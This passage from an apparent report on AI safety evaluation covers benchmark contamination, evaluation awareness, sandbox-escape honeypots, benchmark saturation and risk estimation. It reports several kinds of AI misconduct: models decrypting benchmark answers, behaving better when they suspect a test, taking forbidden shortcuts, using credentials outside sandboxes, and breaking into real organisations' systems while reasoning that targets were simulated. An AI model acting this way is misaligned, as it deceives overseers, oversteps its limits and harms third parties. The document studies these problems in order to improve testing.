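Models with web access can also find answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this happening on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Some of the answers appear in academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, and a model can come across them by accident while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 also recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp measures search skill, not safety, but anyone assessing deployment risk might reasonably care more about the decryption than about the few points it added to the score.

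Safety training can inflate a refusal score even when no test items have leaked into the training data. Developers teach models to refuse by training them on example requests, and these can easily resemble a well-known benchmark because the people who write both tend to imagine harmful requests in the same blatant style. The model then improves more on the benchmark than on real misuse, so the score overstates its safety. This isn't necessarily cheating, and the training may also make the model safer outside the benchmark.

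The same training can lower a capability score. If a model refuses to answer questions about dangerous biology, or its developers have trained it to answer them incorrectly, it will score badly even though someone who asks differently might still get the knowledge from it.

| What happened | Dangerous-capability score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| The training data included items or answers | Too high, overstates danger | Could move either way |
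| The model found answers during the test | Too high, overstates danger | Rarely relevant |
| Safety training used prompts like the benchmark's | Too low if the model declines or fails the items, understates danger | Too high, overstates safety |

Errors that overstate safety can invalidate a rule-out claim. If half of the dangerous models that the earlier hypothetical benchmark caught now passed because of safety training aimed at its prompts, the benchmark's sensitivity would fall from 0.90 to 0.45. The likelihood ratio for a pass would rise to 0.55 / 0.80 = 0.69, and a pass would lower the odds of danger from 1:19 to only about 1:28, instead of 1:152.

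### Detecting contamination

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the benchmark. This misses paraphrases and translations, and it can raise false alarms when a benchmark item quotes a well-known text. A match also doesn't show that the model remembers the passage. Outsiders usually can't run the check, because developers rarely release their training data.

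Benchmark designers can make leaks easier to spot by putting a long random string, often called a canary string, in every file. Developers can then filter documents containing the string out of their training data, and testers can check whether a finished model can complete it. A model that completes the string has almost certainly trained on at least one of the files. Failure to complete it is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the benchmark, since people often copy items into papers and posts without the string, and a model can learn from a file without memorising every part of it. Anthropic's account of the BrowseComp case also includes a canary string, presumably to keep the discussion out of future training data.

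Testers can also compare a model's scores on items published before and after its training cutoff. A large drop on the later items suggests that the model had seen the earlier ones, though the later items might just be harder. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes benchmarks such as LiveBench that regularly add questions from recent sources. These questions are less likely to be in the training data, but an agent with web access may still find the answers.

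Testers can avoid the difference in dates by writing parallel items, which match the original ones in topic and difficulty, and giving both sets to the model. Since nobody can match difficulty perfectly, they also need a comparison model too old to have seen the originals. Suppose the older model scores 50% on the original items and 47% on the new ones, while the model under test scores 72% and 60%. The estimated inflation is (72 − 60) − (50 − 47) = 9 percentage points. With 500 items in each set, the margin of error is about 8.5 points if the four scores are independent, so this method could easily miss an inflation of 5 points.

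Finally, testers can keep the items private. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of safety tests on leading models, does this to keep its items out of training data. This protection is incomplete because testing a proprietary model normally requires sending the items to its developer's servers. Private items are also harder for outsiders to criticise. Golchin and Wetter could count the near-duplicates in AdvBench only because anyone can download it.

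Most of these checks look for leaked text, so they can't detect safety training aimed at a benchmark's style. The training prompts may not share a single sentence with the benchmark items. Parallel items can detect this training if they request the same harm in a different style. New items that closely resemble the originals are best for detecting memorised answers, but they don't work here because a model that has learned to refuse a particular style of request will refuse them too.

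Golchin and Wetter's experiment, in which refusals fell sharply when the alarming wording was removed, comes close to this. It is good evidence that the original scores overstated how safely the models handle such requests. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since any model will find a harmful request harder to recognise without alarming wording, whatever its developers trained it on. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without prompts in the benchmark's style.

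### Being able to recognise a test

Even new, private test items can be easy to recognise as a test. Test recognition, often called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Recognising a test is different from saying that it is a test, and both are different from changing behaviour because of that recognition. Researchers use the same name for measurements of all three, which causes a lot of confusion.

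Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied linear probes to Llama 3.3 70B. These are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts and correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests. The model's internal activity therefore contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but this does not show that the model uses that information.

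In June 2026, OpenAI published much larger measurements on GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). The researchers collected transcripts of the model in traditional tests and in about 300,000 live ChatGPT conversations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classed it as a test or real use. Other automated monitors searched the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning towards an answer. One looked for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for "metagaming", reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the response.

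| Transcripts | Classed as a test | Voiced awareness of an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public, coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (public, mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private, questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
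| MonorepoBench (private, coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector recognised the private benchmarks almost as easily as the public ones, so keeping a benchmark private does little to prevent recognition. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on live conversations involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

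The 5.38% may not apply to coding agents. Williams and colleagues excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the live conversations, although several of the tests consist of coding tasks. Real programmers also ask for particular files, so the detector might misclassify their requests as tests more often. The detector also had a full transcript and a direct question. A model partway through a task has neither, so it could recognise tests much less often when unprompted.

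Models also don't always recognise a test. In OpenAI's forecasting method, the model under test answers real past conversations, and the detector classed only 5.12% of these transcripts as tests. Agents are harder to fool because their tools have to respond convincingly. But when Williams and colleagues gave a tool simulator real code and records of past tool use, another model comparing real and simulated transcripts mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and records, it made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

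### Saying so

Apollo Research (2026) calls awareness "verbalized" when a model notes in its reasoning that it appears to be in a test. Evaluators like this measure because they can read it directly, but it can miss a great deal. In the tests for cheating, the detector recognised every GPT-5.2 transcript as a test, while the model itself mentioned an alignment evaluation in only 1.2%. In most cases the model may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have noticed and not written it down. Apollo Research expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. If so, a fall in verbalized awareness could reflect either less awareness or better concealment.

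So far, models have mostly become more likely to say they suspect they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never saying this to saying it nearly as often as American ones within a few months. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

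Detecting unspoken test awareness requires access to the model's internals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, considered that it might be in a test, without saying so, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy, where the results matter most.

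*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the stricter measure Anthropic used for Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures come from different tests with different definitions, so they do not form a trend.

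### Acting on it

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model that recognises a test could mislead evaluators. It could deliberately underperform on a capability test, which is known as sandbagging, or it could appear safer and more cooperative than it is in real use. Both understate the danger. Sandbagging lowers a capability score and leaked answers raise it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

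GPT-5.2's recognition rates show how large the error could be in the worst case. Suppose a model misbehaved in 10% of the conversations it took to be real and in none of those it took to be tests. If it classified conversations as well as the detector did, it would misbehave in about 9.5% of live conversations but at most 0.11% of test conversations, a rate about 85 times lower. Nothing in the data suggests that GPT-5.2 behaves like this, but a low rate of misbehaviour on such tests could not rule it out.

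Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable live use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often expressed a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

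Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them that the task was an evaluation did not significantly change the success rate. The rate rose substantially when the models were told the test's real objective and fell when they were told a false one. This makes sense, because a model can't deliberately do well on a test without identifying what counts as doing well. It also suggests that most measurements of recognition measure slightly the wrong thing, since a model can correctly recognise that it is being tested and still misjudge what the testers want.

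*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* reports a small experiment by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) using a honeypot, a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

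However, the line also says that the test measures behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. The two studies also used different models. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose this line because it was the most telling change in an earlier experiment, so the size of the effect may not hold for other prompts or tasks.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the sandbox

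Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test.

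Anthropic later published details of a test of this kind in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives agents routine tasks and leaves something outside the sandbox that would help to finish them. It has more than 1,700 scenarios, and none of the prompts authorises the agent to leave the sandbox. In the most serious category, the agent uses outside resources without reasonably believing it has permission. Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of scenarios, while the newest models, including Mythos 5.2, did it in 0.6% to 1.6%. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) also reports these figures. They don't seem to measure the same thing as the 39% and 3.1%, but both measures fell by more than 90%.

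One explanation is that Anthropic taught the model to respect boundaries. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers think new training data and practice environments may have helped, though they have not fully established the cause. Opus 5.5's results support this explanation, because it did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 while voicing less suspicion. The newest models also reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of Siren scenarios. A model trying to look good to its examiners would be unlikely to do this, unless it treated looking around as harmless.

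Alternatively, the model may have recognised the trap. If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and otherwise did no better than Mythos 5, it would score 3.1% by suspecting a test in 1 − 3.1/39 = 92% of scenarios. This is a worst case, not an estimate, but given AISI's 96%, it isn't absurd. However, AISI used a different test, and considering that something might be a test is far from being sure.

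The honeypot experiment also gives this reading some support. peralice found that Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts in most honeypots but exploited flaws in an ordinary coding benchmark that nobody had designed as a trap. This result is relevant to Mythos 5.2 because the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). However, the benchmark was a single task, and cheating on performance measurements is not much like using somebody's credentials.

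Anthropic could distinguish the two readings by running the same scenarios with a line that calls them a behavioural test, with a line that calls them ordinary work, and with no line at all. If the model has learned to respect boundaries, it should reach outside the sandbox at nearly the same rate in all three conditions. The lines must not mention the sandbox's rules, because describing those rules was enough to reduce how often models reached outside by 68% to 96%. About 800 scenarios per condition would usually be enough to detect a rise from 3.1% to 6%, and Siren has more than twice that many.

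Anthropic could also suppress the internal activity associated with test awareness and see whether misuse returns, or look for similar misuse in records of real sandboxed work. cheema's main complaint, which is fair, is that the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, gives little information about how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A higher awareness figure is a reason to trust the sandbox result less, but it's hard to say how much less without knowing the effect on behaviour.

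Training seems more likely to explain most of the fall, mainly because of Opus 5.5. Even so, 3.1% isn't a good estimate of how often the model would misuse credentials in live use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

### When the simulation was real

Models can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

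Anthropic later found a fourth case, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers all four. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

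Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth incident. A second search, of about 481 million, found all four again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from the same evaluation partner, so the search may be worse at finding incidents that look different from these.

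In a separate incident, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. As in the other incidents, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases, so 9 in 43 isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users would see such actions.

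*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's evaluation in a simulation to test whether the models' behaviour could be excused by a belief that nobody could get hurt. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

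Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, because a model that behaves badly when it believes it is in a simulation could wrongly believe the same after release. Test recognition therefore weakens a rule-in claim much less than a rule-out claim, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave badly elsewhere.

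## Saturation and what a near-perfect score can still show

A benchmark becomes much less useful once nearly every model passes it, even if it has never leaked and models don't recognise it as a test. Evaluators call this saturation. An eye chart has the same limitation if every patient can read the bottom line.

### Why information runs out near the limit

The item response model described earlier also shows how much each item contributes to the estimate of a model's ability. An item's information is

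I = a² P (1 − P)

where P is the model's probability of passing the item and a is the item's discrimination. With a discrimination of 1.5, an item carries 0.56 units of information about a model that passes it half the time, but only 0.04 about a model that passes it 98% of the time.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A test of 100 such items has a standard error of about 0.13 if the model passes half of them and 0.48 if it passes 98%. A tester would need almost 1,300 of the easy items to match the precision of 100 items that the model passes half the time. The formula is symmetrical, so an item that a model passes 2% of the time gives as little information as one it passes 98% of the time.

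Spagliardi and colleagues found severe saturation on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 human-written adversarial dialogues. Of 77 models, 67 scored above 95%. The item response model still gave these 67 ability estimates ranging from 1.19 to 6.06, with almost five units between scores of 95.7% and 99.9%. The highest estimates must be imprecise, since a model that scores 99.9% has failed only one item. But the gap is also visible in the raw counts, since a model that scores 95.7% has failed 43. When scores are close to 100%, comparing failure rates is usually more helpful than comparing pass rates, provided that the failures aren't mostly errors by the judge.

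### Faulty items lower the ceiling

The highest score a model can legitimately reach is often below 100%, because some items have a wrong answer key or no solution. If the key is wrong for 30 of a benchmark's 500 multiple-choice items, a model that knows every answer will score 94%. A model that gets 2% of the sound items wrong will score about 92%, and three quarters of its apparent errors will be due to the key. A score above 94% would be suspicious, since a model could reach it only by matching some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it had memorised them.

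*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found documented quality problems, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and contamination, in 40 of 60 language model benchmarks. These 40 were more often saturated than the rest, but they were also older on average (51.5 months against 30.9), so it's unclear whether the problems contributed to saturation.

On a test of dangerous capability, a hidden ceiling on scores can make models look safer than they are. If faulty items limit every model to 70% and the developer's cut-off is 75%, no model can reach the cut-off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a ceiling in SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can find security flaws in the software that runs web pages' code. The public grading program could not reliably trace which flaw a model's solution had triggered. OpenAI added an AI agent that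 audits each solution, and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

If a refusal benchmark includes acceptable requests mislabeled as harmful, a model can get a perfect score only by refusing requests it should help with.

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues classed 29 of their 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

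saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = gap / standard error

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. The count of 29 is less certain than it sounds, partly because of how the standard error is calculated. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, the calculation replaces the number of items with its square root, so a benchmark with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. If the best model scores 95% on it and the fifth-best 93%, the index is 0.70, just enough to count as high. Yet when all 10,000 items are counted, that gap is about six standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. Varying the settings left the ranking of benchmarks similar, but fewer than half of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Most of those that changed category moved only to a neighbouring one.

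The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. Since nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, the index uses the best score so far, so some of the 29 benchmarks may be stagnant rather than saturated.

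Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant, and a snapshot can't show how long each benchmark took to saturate. Still, the 43% figure suggests that a new benchmark has a fair chance of being saturated within two years. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but the index is calculated partly from the number of items, which explains at least some of this result. The sample consists mostly of general capability benchmarks, so the figures may not apply to tests of refusal.

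Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, though there were only four of them, far too few to settle the question. A private benchmark can still saturate because keeping items private doesn't stop models from getting better at the task. For example, SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out how a program functions without its source code, using programs that its designers developed privately. In the first OpenAI system card to include it, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the benchmark within four attempts per item.

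Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in expert-curated benchmarks than in crowdsourced ones of comparable age. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the effects of age and curation are hard to separate with 60 benchmarks.

### What saturation means for different claims

A positive result on the earlier hypothetical benchmark multiplied the odds of danger by 4.5. Once every current model scores above the cut-off, dangerous and harmless models alike test positive, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and a positive result no longer changes the odds. A developer can't use the benchmark to rule out the danger either, because no model gets a negative result.

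A near-perfect score is still good evidence that the model can do what the items ask, though not that it would help a person cause harm. After such a score, a developer can no longer argue that its model is safe because it lacks the knowledge the benchmark tests.

A near-perfect score on a saturated refusal test is evidence that a model refuses the kind of request tested, but not that two models with such scores are equally safe, because they may differ on harder requests that the test leaves out. The test can still show when a new model is worse than earlier ones. If a developer's last five models all scored 99% and the next one scores 90%, something has probably gone wrong in training. OpenAI keeps jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing for this purpose and checks that new models still resist them.

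OpenAI had already replaced its standard refusal tests, which had become relatively saturated, with difficult conversations based on real use. It built the new tests around cases that its existing models were not handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. This way of choosing items also favours newer models. Suppose two models each mishandle 5% of requests, independently. On a test containing only requests that the older model mishandled, the older model would score about 0% and the newer one about 95%, although they are equally safe. The real effect is presumably much smaller, but some of a new model's improvement on these tests could come from the choice of items.

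### What developers did when their tests saturated

The 2026 system cards show that developers made safety decisions after some of their tests had stopped being informative. OpenAI's framework has two levels of concern, High and Critical. In biology, High roughly covers models that could help novices create known threats, and Critical includes models that could help experts create new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 makes a similar distinction between known and novel weapons.

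| Developer and risk | What happened to the tests | Decision | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | OpenAI retired two saturated tests and now uses six others | Critical | Newer tests and expert-led trials |
| OpenAI, known biological threats | Two of four tests may be saturated; OpenAI may retire them | High | Scores, as a precaution |
| OpenAI, novel biological threats | OpenAI retired two flawed tests and added three | Below Critical | Scores below provisional thresholds |
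| Anthropic, known weapons | The model passed the marks for concern on most tests | Treated as over the threshold | Precaution |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model passed at least one mark for concern on each automated test | Below the threshold | Expert judgement |
| Anthropic, influence campaigns | The test appeared saturated | Inconclusive | None |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Anthropic stopped running its older tests | Below the threshold | Staff experience and measures of research pace |

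OpenAI's decision on cyberattacks relied least on saturated tests. It retired two of them, a set of hacking exercises and CVE-Bench, which it had used to assess the lower level, High. Some of the newer tests are already saturated too. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated this result. On one item, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different old flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's training cutoff. Astra still did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination can't fully explain its perfect score.

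The most relevant evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 below Critical in July 2026, when its models could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. In September, its experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised without offering any ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they gave Astra the official release, and it produced a working attack on that in another 12 hours. It also broke into the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That is a reason for some caution about how often Astra would succeed, but it doesn't disprove the successes OpenAI's experts observed.

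For known biological threats, both companies used high scores as a reason to apply safeguards without concluding that the danger was real. One of OpenAI's possibly saturated tests has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with a cut-off of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly and declined to answer many of the others. OpenAI counted these refusals, the equivalent of 16 questions, as correct, which raised the score to 90% and put Astra above the cut-off. Counting refusals as correct gives a sensible upper bound, but a model that refused every question would score 100%.

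OpenAI says that human laboratory trials might still change its conclusion. Anthropic similarly finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses its threshold for known weapons, and treats the model as if it does. This seems a reasonable response to a saturated test when the safeguards are not too burdensome and the possible harm is catastrophic. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic relied on a comparison with an earlier model. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. Such a comparison takes little work, but any mistake in the assessment of the earlier model carries over to the new one.

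For novel weapons, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce specialists, although it did better than three quarters of 57 skilled human participants on one automated test of designing RNA sequences. Anthropic considers the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient", and it relied heavily on experts who had worked with the model. They reported that it rarely had original ideas and gave overly optimistic plans until someone challenged it.

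Those weaknesses are relevant, and a short test could easily miss them. But the experts disagreed. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero on the same scale. Most of the testing also used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. The rule-out claim is therefore less certain than the decision alone suggests, and Anthropic restricted access to advanced biology anyway.

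Recent models had passed the highest human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. Its most important evidence is that its staff used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing them. This is probably more informative than another perfect score, but it is much harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic keeps many of its measures of research pace confidential.

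### Replacing a saturated test

Replacing a saturated benchmark with harder questions requires somebody to know the answers. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a talk on this problem by Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks. The latest models match or beat human experts on many biology benchmarks. Nedungadi says this is because an answer key records what experts agree on, and models predict that agreement better than any individual expert does. Experts have no consensus on questions at the edge of their field, so those questions have no reliable answer key.

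SecureBio's alternative is to take the answers from experiments. In its Predictive Bio Bench, the model reads a description of an experiment that researchers have run but not published, and predicts the result. OpenAI's three new biology tests also use unpublished data. Using unpublished results solves the grading problem and makes leaks unlikely, at least until the data are published. But it doesn't establish what score would be dangerous. OpenAI says the thresholds are difficult to set, and it chose provisional ones with help from a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, below the threshold of 0.60. That supports a rule-out claim only if the danger begins at roughly 0.60 and the task is a good stand-in for designing something harmful.

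A replacement can also be too hard. Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% on one of the biology tests that OpenAI retired, in which models predicted which proteins bind to a target. By the information formula, a test with scores this low measures ability nearly as poorly as one that every model passes. But OpenAI retired it mainly because a variable name in the test environment revealed that each question had a single correct answer, and some earlier versions of the model had noticed.

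Adaptive tests avoid both extremes by matching each new item to the model's estimated ability. Different models therefore get different items, so these tests are no longer static benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate the full score on several safety benchmarks from about ten adaptively chosen items. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, Spagliardi and colleagues needed only six to reproduce the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.91. Adaptive testing saves a lot of money, but it can't provide information that the original items lack. If every item in the pool is easy, the test will use the least easy ones and soon run out of them. Comparing models that answered different items also depends on the item response model being right, so Spagliardi and colleagues recommend a fixed subset when comparability matters most.

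New versions of a benchmark make comparisons over time harder. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, some with images. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. This is probably right, because OpenAI's version of the test has 322 questions, and a gap of 0.04 on a test that size is only about one standard error. But comparing one model's score on the old version with the other's score on the new version would mean comparing results from two different tests. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its system cards for similar reasons. Developers can reduce the problem by testing several models on both versions and by keeping some questions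 in both.

A developer that replaced each test as its models passed, and set the next threshold just above their current scores, would never have to report a dangerous model. OpenAI's new biology tests don't fit this pattern, since Astra was also below the thresholds on the retired tests and OpenAI had begun replacing them before it tested Astra. Still, outsiders would have less reason to worry if developers set the rules for retiring tests in advance, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend to benchmark designers.

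Longer tasks leave more room for improvement, and in cybersecurity a program can often check whether an attack worked without an expert. But each task is expensive, so there are few of them. CyScenarioBench, one of Irregular's tests of long attacks, has ten challenges. Astra solved nine at least once and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. The 95% interval for nine successes out of ten is about 60% to 98%, and Astra has almost reached the limit of this test as well.

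Testers can sometimes separate high-scoring models by limiting how much computing each may use. In another talk at the Seoul workshop, Noam Brown of OpenAI described a cyber test on which GPT-5.5 scored 82% and its predecessor 79%. The difference in actual use was much larger, because the older model had reached its score by thinking for longer. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* reports that Brown recommends testing at several budgets and extrapolating, since the newest models keep improving even after tens of millions of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). This is especially good advice for rule-out claims, because a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. Limiting computing doesn't help with every saturated test, though. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried.

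## Turning a score into an estimate of risk

A developer can't use a benchmark score alone to calculate how much harm a model would cause, even if the benchmark is fresh, models still differ on it, the judge is accurate and the model doesn't recognise the test. The calculation also needs numbers from outside the benchmark.

### The steps from a failure to harm

For misuse of a chatbot, the calculation is roughly

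expected harm = number of requests × share that are relevant × failure rate × share of failures that lead to harm × average severity

Suppose a product receives 10 million requests a month, and 0.1% of them ask for help with fraud. If the model helps with 5% of those 10,000 requests, it fails 500 times. If 1% of the failures lead to a fraud that would not otherwise have happened, and the average loss is $2,000, the expected harm is five additional frauds a month, with total losses of $10,000.

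| Step | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| How often relevant requests occur | Live traffic, or public chat logs as a substitute |
| How often the model fails on them | A refusal benchmark, if its items resemble live requests |
| How many failures lead to harm | Human trials, investigations of incidents, expert judgement |
| How severe the harm is | Court awards, injury records, estimates of financial losses |

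A refusal benchmark provides evidence about only the second step. A capability benchmark helps estimate the third, because a more capable model's failures are more useful to an attacker. Neither provides evidence about the first or last step.

The steps also affect one another. If a model becomes very good at fraud, each failure may do more harm, and more fraudsters may use the model, which raises the number of relevant requests. Because the steps are multiplied together, the least certain one usually accounts for most of the uncertainty in the estimate. Reducing the failure rate from 5% to 4% cuts the expected harm by a fifth, but the estimate is hardly more useful if the share of failures that lead to harm could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

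### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

Yu and colleagues carry out the first two steps for 20 models, using the formula

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of live requests in the category

The table shows results per 100,000 requests for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench 2024, and the share of live requests is estimated from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published.

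| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Frequency printed in the main text | Recomputed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 120 | 1,150 |

The main text of the review gets the last two categories wrong. It lists refusal rates of 80.6% for violence and 84.8% for sexual content, which would give frequencies of about 150 and 900, but the printed frequencies are 1,150 and 120. The review's appendix shows that the main table swapped the two categories' refusal rates and results but not their shares of requests. With the appendix's refusal rates, the formula gives all four printed products. The mistake matters because the main text cites violence and extremism as its example of high exposure, when the model produces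 nearly ten times as much sexual content.

Weighting preserves the ranking of models within a category but can change it when categories are combined, so Yu and colleagues' claim that weighting preserves the ranking does not always hold. Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests on a simple average of the four categories, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 83%, so Opus looks slightly safer. But when the categories are weighted by their shares in WildChat, Opus would answer about 20 of these requests in every 1,000 it received and Llama about 14, because Opus refused less of the sexual content.

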